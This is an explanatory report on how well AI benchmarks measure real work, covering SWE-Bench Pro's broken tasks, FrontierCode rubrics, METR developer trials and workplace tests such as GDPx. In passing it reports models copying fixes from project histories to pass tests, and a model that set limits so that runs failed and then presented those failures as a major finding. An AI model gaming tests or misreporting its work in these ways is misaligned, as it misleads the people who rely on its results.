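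Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists GPT-5 as the top scorer on the public tasks at launch, with 23.3%. Eight months later, the best model scored 80.3%. Part of this rise comes from a change in how people ran the test. GPT-5 ran at a medium setting, with limits of 50 turns and $2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits but 42.7% in Deng and colleagues' main results, which mention no cost limit. The best score in those results was 43.6%, which would make the rise about 37 points instead of 57.

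### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would use the new benchmark on a public dashboard because it gave a clearer signal than Verified. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026.

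OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code, and a researcher read their findings and made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
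- Five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there are missing from both counts.

Some of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as tests that enforce unstated details and descriptions that omit something the tests require. Other tasks had misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. The remaining faults were tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

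If 200 tasks are broken, as the agents found, a model that solves every sound task and no others scores 72.6%. If 249 are broken, as the engineers found, it scores 65.9%. By either count, any score above 72.6% must include passes on broken tasks. The top score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passed tasks, of which at least 56 are broken by the agents' count and at least 105 by the engineers'.

Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. By the engineers' count, about 69 of the 249 broken tasks had tests that checked too little. Even if the top model passed all of those and every sound task, it would need another 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault to reach its score, or 26 by the agents' count. To pass such a task, a model has to meet a requirement that the description leaves out or contradicts. It might infer the requirement from the project's conventions, or it might have memorized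 the original fix.

The second possibility is plausible. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro in its index of coding agents in June, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The new benchmark was DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The switch raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

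Datacurve had also tried to measure Pro's grading errors directly. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it drew 30 tasks at random from each of the two benchmarks, collected three attempts by each of ten model configurations, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of right ones.

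These rates make *s* 0.76 and *f* 0.085 in the formula, so a model that solved every task would score 76%. The best model soon scored higher than that. Either the rates do not hold for the whole benchmark, or the grader accepted a far larger share of the top model's right answers than of other models', which would happen if that model had seen the fixes.

For DeepSWE the corresponding error rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's and used another model as the judge, but DeepSWE's design makes a low rate plausible. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and wrote each grader by hand to check what the program does rather than how the code is arranged. Based on its two audits, OpenAI similarly called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models, though it named no replacement for Pro.

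### FrontierCode's rubrics

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark of that kind, FrontierCode, in June 2026 (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). It is meant to measure whether a project would merge the change, which is what METR's maintainers had judged. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so a model has more to work out for itself and the grader has to handle a wider range of right answers.

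Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse outright any change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, if the blockers carry 8 of a task's 10 points and two style criteria carry 1 point each, a solution that fails only one style criterion scores 90%.

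The grader checks these criteria in several ways:

- It runs ordinary tests on the solution, along with the project's own build and formatting checks.
- It runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code has not detected the fault.
- It checks the scope of the change, for example by limiting which files the model may touch and how many lines it may add.
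- On open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording of the solution before they run. This is another remedy for the `get_annotation` problem, and it does not require giving the names away.
- A language model reads the change and scores its quality against written instructions.

Each developer also tested their own grader for false passes by acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to get a wrong solution accepted. They then checked for false fails by confirming that a valid solution unlike the reference passed. Each also had to write four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Devin looked for further loopholes, and a researcher at Cognition reviewed every task.

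Lu and colleagues give an example of a problem that the rubrics catch. A C++ project wanted all its warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error output. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would not detect the problem. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of each warning would move. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

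That objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Using a rubric to apply one maintainer's judgement consistently to every model makes the comparison fair, but does not show that other maintainers would share that judgement.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 led on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, with only 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. But the scores depend heavily on which tasks are counted. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which works out to about 87% on the easiest 50. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on Diamond and, by the same calculation, about 79% on the easiest 50.

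Lu and colleagues ran five trials of each model at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the level with the highest average. Choosing the best level biases the scores slightly upward, as when a company tests several variants and publishes the best, and it favours models with more levels.

Lu and colleagues state their main accuracy claim in two ways that are not interchangeable. In one place they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". False positives are wrong solutions that the grader accepts, while misclassification errors also include correct solutions that it rejects. With a strict rubric, a grader could easily accept fewer wrong solutions but reject more correct ones.

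Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent leaks. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells Devin and trains its own coding models. Parts of the grading rely on a language model, which might score code higher for resembling its own, or adapt a test so loosely that a faulty solution passes.

Version 1.1 dealt with one loophole. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, models may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the model consulted a source that contains the solution. Epoch lists the scores on its site but takes them from Cognition's data.

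### Version 2.0 and unstated requirements

Cognition's post *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) introduces a larger and stricter version of the benchmark. It draws on 55% more projects and adds tasks that fix security flaws or improve speed. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. In 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version, the reference differs from the change the project merged, because reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged change. SWE-bench had used the merged change as its standard of correctness.

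Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers, which makes the grader's accuracy more important. If each blocker wrongly failed a good solution 2% of the time, independently of the others, a task with 10 blockers would reject 18% of good solutions, and a task with 14 would reject 25%. Such errors could account for part of any fall in scores between the versions, although Cognition also audited the criteria more rigorously.

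Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and the model is supposed to find and fix both. In the SymPy task, which OpenAI counted as flawed, the tests similarly covered two issues that the description did not mention. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the missing requirement from the instructions and the surrounding code. OpenAI's agents applied much the same standard in the audit of Pro, when they separated ambiguity that the code could resolve from requirements that nobody could have guessed. The standard is reasonable, but people can disagree about whether a given task meets it.

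The stricter version spread the models out much more:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
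| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between first and last place grew from 11 points to 28, and the top two models moved well ahead of the others. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth. This is some evidence that Cognition did not design version 2.0 to favor its own model. It could also mean that Cognition's developers had used the earlier version to guide SWE-2's training, and that part of the gain did not carry over to new tasks.

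## What happens in actual use: trials and whole-job tests

Cognition uses rubrics to judge code much as a maintainer would, but the model still starts from a task that someone else has chosen and described. Working out what needs doing is often a large part of a job. To capture more of the job, researchers can run a randomized trial, in which chance determines whether people work with or without AI. They can also give a model a whole assignment like those professionals get and judge what it delivers.

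### What a self-contained task leaves out

Suppose a manager asks an analyst why sales in the northern region fell last spring. A benchmark version of this task would come with a tidy spreadsheet and have one correct answer. In the office, the analyst has to find the figures in three systems and notices that the region's borders changed in April. A colleague in the warehouse remembers a late delivery that nobody wrote down. After reading the first draft, the manager explains that the real question is whether to close a shop. If the analyst uses AI, the result also depends on how well the analyst describes the problem and spots the model's mistakes.

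A test without these difficulties tends to make a model look better than it would be at work. But a test can also make a model look worse, because it leaves out help that an office provides. Suppose a job has four stages and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. On its own, it completes about 66% of jobs. If somebody catches every failed stage and lets the model try once more, with the same chance of success, each stage works 99% of the time and the model completes about 96% of jobs.

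Experiments with human programmers can have the same weakness as benchmarks. One early experiment found a 56% speedup from AI, but the task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of visible tests. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that most software work is nothing like this and that the models had probably seen many similar servers in training. Studies of programmers' ordinary work found gains of 14 to 51%, but they counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase by making code longer or splitting one change into several.

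### Developers who felt faster than they were

Becker and colleagues at METR measured how long developers took to complete tasks chosen in advance. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their own open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real work, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. Most developers who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025.

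The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. According to the developers' own records for each task, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the study's setting, in which people worked on large projects that they knew well and that had high standards. The result is therefore not evidence that AI slows programmers in general.

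In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
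| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new figures point towards a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the figures unreliable, because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

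This kind of selection hides part of the benefit. Suppose all tasks take an hour, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will show only 17%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports the concern. It estimates a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so developers could apparently tell, to some extent, which tasks AI would speed up.

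METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of people's work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. The two can differ because people may use AI to quickly do jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

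Records of finished work don't depend on people's memory, but they have no comparison group. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the main contributors made changes worth an estimated 24 hours or more of unassisted work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier, which was only two days out of 101. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

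### Novices with capable models

Unlike the developers in METR's trials, who could judge whether the code was good, members of the public often cannot judge medical advice. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024, or whatever source they would normally consult.

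| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, averaged | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the comparison group on either question. When tested alone, the models received the full scenario, whereas participants often left out important symptoms. In many conversations the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

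These percentages are a poor guide to how well chatbots perform in late 2026. But patients still have to decide what to tell a chatbot and which of its suggestions to trust, and a test that gives the model a complete case cannot measure how well they do this.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting experiments. To test whether this helps beginners, the study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together represent the core steps of making a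 virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The trial found no significant benefit but could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, which would matter for the biology risk thresholds that AI companies set.

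Other results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent, because a person has to get through the early ones to reach the later ones. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

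The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved copying and joining pieces of DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because watching someone handle the equipment helps more than reading about it.

### Three tests built from professional work

Whole-job tests are quicker to repeat than trials because they measure the model's work without a human user. These tests differ from one another in how the work is chosen, how much information the model gets and who judges the result.

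OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience create tasks from their own work. There are 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, according to a poster on *GDPval*. Experts compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

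*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, from a much earlier generation than today's, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

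SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, released GDPx at the start of November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. GDPx therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, chosen without regard to each sector's share of the economy.

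| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | professionals' own jobs in large sectors | completed freelance projects | specialist firms, in fields chosen for high value |
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects | 206 tasks |
| Information supplied | instructions and the files needed | the client's brief and files | a simulated workplace to search |
| Standard | a human expert's work | work a client would accept | criteria for each task, all-or-nothing in law and finance |

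GDPval gives the model the material it needs, so it largely doesn't test the search for facts. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx task in which a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The usual time limit is eight hours. OpenAI has since built a second version of GDPval for its own use, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, though the gain alone doesn't show how high either model scored.

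Human judgement lets GDPval cover tasks with no single right answer, but it adds noise. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis objected that GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Such disagreement makes the verdict on any one task unreliable. It affects an average over hundreds of tasks less, unless the experts share a bias, such as a preference for polished layout.

On the main GDPx leaderboard of November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. The top score at the launch a few weeks earlier was 12%. With 206 tasks, the gap between the top two models has a standard error of up to about 4 points, unless they are compared task by task. Their 3-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better, but both models' lead over Carbon is harder to attribute to chance.

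Each field counts for one-eleventh of the total, so a model that failed everything in law and finance but did the rest perfectly would score 82%. At launch, every model scored zero in law and only Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters also lower some scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second leaderboard that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit, and they think either leaderboard is defensible. The main one is more useful to a biologist whose requests the filter blocks, and the second to someone who wants to know what the model could do without the filter.

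Kan and colleagues also claim that GDPx captures the true ranking in these fields, although many people on social media preferred Gemini 4 Neon, which ranks sixth with 10.1%. They attribute its popularity to how pleasant it is to work with, and concede that OpenAI's latest models are very unpleasant. For people who work with a model all day, pleasantness is part of how well it does the job, but a test in which the model works alone cannot measure it.

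Tamindir reports that the 14 firms that supplied the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI companies. A developer that had bought similar material from one of them could have an advantage on the test, even if none of the actual tasks had leaked.

### Why a low score can hide a useful model

A model that scores 19% on GDPx can still be useful for more than 19% of work. The benchmark's tasks were chosen to be hard, to leave room for improvement, and most office work is easier. A model can also be useful for work that it usually gets wrong.

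Suppose a person needs time *T* to do a job alone. With AI, the person spends time *c* on instructions and checking, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person throws the result away and starts again. The expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

This is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For a five-hour job with half an hour of instructions and checking, the model saves time on average even if it usually fails, as long as it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. For a 10-minute job with 8 minutes of instructions and checking, it has to succeed in more than 80% of attempts, so a model that usually gets the job right can still waste time. METR's first group of developers may have been closer to the second case, since they knew their projects well and could do many tasks quickly themselves.

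The formula is too pessimistic when people can repair a failed attempt. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes an April 2026 test of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that took bankers an average of five hours. The bankers would not have sent any of the results to a client as they stood, so every model would score zero on an all-or-nothing test of readiness. They thought 13% of the results needed light changes, 19% moderate changes and 41% a major rework, and that 27% were unusable. Yet more than half said they would use the AI's work as a starting point.

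Strict grading lowers scores more when a task has more requirements. The banking test averaged 150 criteria per task. A model that met each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 150 on only 5% of tasks. Real errors tend to cluster, so perfect results are somewhat more common than that. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, a June 2026 test that spreads the information over thousands of messages and files, has a similar rule. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks.

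But the formula is too optimistic when checking is unreliable. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models made errors that are easy to notice, such as missing whole files or producing unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would catch only by comparing several sources. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore take longer to find. Someone who skips the checking will think the model saves more time than it does.

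### Epoch's own work as a test

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that staff apply to one another. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a human had submitted it, so an all-or-nothing rule would have given both models a score of zero. In November, Hong found that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

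The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A colleague reviewing the setup could have told it to raise the limit and rerun the experiment, but a single-attempt test doesn't allow for such feedback.

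Both rounds used only a handful of tasks from one research group, so the results are a better guide to Epoch's own hiring than to the labour market. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score on the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, and that average could stay flat even as AI takes over more of the work.

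### Hurricane forecasts

In hurricane forecasting, the test is almost the same as the job. A model predicts where the centre of a storm will be in, say, three days, and forecasters later measure how far the prediction was from the actual position. The average of these distances is the model's track error, and a similar comparison of wind speeds gives its intensity error. The US National Hurricane Center publishes both errors for its own forecasts and for the models it uses.

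A live forecast cannot be contaminated, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes it. It also tests the model on real storms, so nobody has to guess whether success on the test carries over to them. In November 2025, Eric Berger reported in Ars Technica that, on preliminary figures for that year's Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model had an average five-day track error of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the US government's main global model. Forecasters could use those figures directly to decide which model to trust.

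Track error is still an incomplete measure. A season has only a dozen or so storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same mistakes, so a few unusual storms can change the ranking. A 50-mile error may hardly matter over open ocean, but near a coast it can lead the wrong city to evacuate. Track error also leaves out rainfall, flooding, and whether people who receive a good warning act on it.

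## How a new benchmark is shown to be valid

Most benchmarks test something that only resembles the real work, because few jobs produce results as quick and clear as hurricane forecasting, where forecasters can check a model against the storm within days. Benchmark makers therefore need evidence that their scores mean what users will take them to mean. Educational and psychological testers have long sorted such evidence into types, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

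### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose some law firms commission a test of legal drafting. A model drafts 200 contract clauses, and a grader decides whether each is acceptable. The firms want a higher score to mean that supervising lawyers will have less to correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. The scores might show which model drafts better supply contracts without showing that a firm can stop checking the drafts. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise stating the exact claim first and listing what would have to be true for the scores to support it. They then recommend collecting evidence for and against each condition and narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports.

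*Content* evidence shows whether the tasks are a fair sample of the work. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), an evaluation of contract drafting, covers 22 types of clause and 34 ways a clause can fail, because a clause can read well and still be badly drafted. If the firms' test contained only confidentiality clauses, it would be too narrow, however well lawyers graded the answers.

*Criterion* evidence concerns whether the score predicts an outcome outside the test. For the firms, that outcome could be the share of a model's clauses that supervising lawyers accept without changing the substance. This is the most direct support for the firms' claim, and benchmark makers seldom have it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in three quite different fields (education, healthcare and software engineering) and found that systems with strong benchmark scores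 often failed to be reliably useful. A collection of cases cannot show how common such failures are.

A benchmark has *convergent* evidence of validity when its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, such as an older test of contract drafting. It has *discriminant* evidence when its results differ from those of tests of other abilities. If the drafting test ranks models exactly as a mathematics test does, it probably measures general ability, and the firms could have used the mathematics test.

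Discriminant evidence is hard to get for language models, because a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at most others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid professional work. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. When Zhu held out each professional benchmark in turn, a plain average of the other 11 predicted 77% of the variation in its scores. A summary with three dimensions predicted 81%, although that advantage disappeared with some statistical methods.

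The firms should therefore check how well an average of existing benchmarks predicts scores on their test. They should also compare models released at about the same time, because scores on two tests of unrelated skills will correlate if each new generation of models does better on both. Zhu found that the main dimension closely tracked release date.

### The evidence benchmark makers usually give

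Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how often researchers who publish benchmarks supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit and left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each. These are some of the results:

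| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

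The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that merely suggest their design is closer to what users want. The percentages are also approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

In 27% of the papers, at least some of the tasks came from whatever material was easy to get. This can bias a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, questions from a mathematics contest that bans calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so scores on them are weak evidence of how a model handles larger numbers.

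Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts:

- Define the ability, including what the test leaves out.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the work.
- Explain the limits of any reused material.
- Prepare for contamination, for example by holding back some tasks.
- Use statistics to compare models.
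- Study the models' errors.
- Justify the claim that the test is valid.

They tried the checklist on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use its scores to measure general logical reasoning. A model can reason correctly but still make an arithmetic mistake. To separate reasoning from arithmetic, they suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the grader calculate the result.

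A checklist can only show that the makers of a test thought about its weaknesses. The law firms could complete all eight parts without comparing scores with what their supervising lawyers accept.

### Tests that share a label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety properties such as bias. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Eight benchmarks were saturated or had formatting problems, so the main results cover the other 48.

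The capability tests showed convergent validity but mostly lacked discriminant validity. Scores on reasoning tests, for example, correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge tests as with one another. Only summarization scores correlated more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other capabilities. General ability probably explains much of this pattern, and Desai and colleagues did not control for it.

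Pairs of safety tests labelled as measuring the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near zero or below. The tests may still be sound, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours, but a good result on one bias test is a poor reason to expect a good result on another. Models that scored better on tests of refusal tended to score worse on tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), as the tests' designers intended.

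The format of a test also affected the ranking. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept. Tests graded by a language model mostly grouped together, so if two drafting tests use AI judges, their agreement may come partly from the judging. Agreement between tests with different kinds of grader is better evidence that they measure drafting skill.

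Desai and colleagues also found individual tests that seem to measure something other than what their labels indicate. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model with a gender bias may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

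Social scientists usually compare a new test with one already validated. Desai and colleagues warn that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so a new benchmark's results may only match those of another invalid one. They therefore compared each benchmark with a group of tests. This makes the result less dependent on one bad test, but the tests in a group can share a fault.

### Agreeing with the old test and failing to predict

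Suppose the firms' new test replaces an older one, and both use an AI judge that likes full, confident clauses. Six models take both tests and then draft clauses for real contracts for a month. These invented figures show the results:

| Model | Old test | New test | Clauses lawyers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 88 | 79 | 58% |
| Beech | 84 | 70 | 66% |
| Cherry | 81 | 73 | 49% |
| Hazel | 75 | 64 | 71% |
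| Maple | 70 | 58 | 62% |
| Rowan | 66 | 51 | 54% |

The new test is harder, leaves more room for improvement, and has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old one. But neither test correlates well with the lawyers' decisions (−0.14 for the new test and 0.09 for the old one). The lawyers mostly rejected clauses that contradicted other parts of the contract, and neither test checks for such contradictions. A firm that bought the top scorer would get Alder, although Hazel's work needs the least correction.

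Agreement with the old test would have been useful evidence if the firms had known how well the old test predicted outcomes. Let *a* be the correlation between the two tests and *b* the correlation between the old test and the outcome, for the same models. The new test's correlation with the outcome must then lie within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.94 and *b* = 0.8, the range is 0.55 to 0.96, so the new test must predict outcomes at least moderately well for those models. If *b* is unknown, *a* alone doesn't show whether the new test predicts outcomes.

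Six models are also too few to show that the test is invalid. A correlation of −0.14 among six models is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.8. Even with 20 models, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value from about −0.44 to 0.44.

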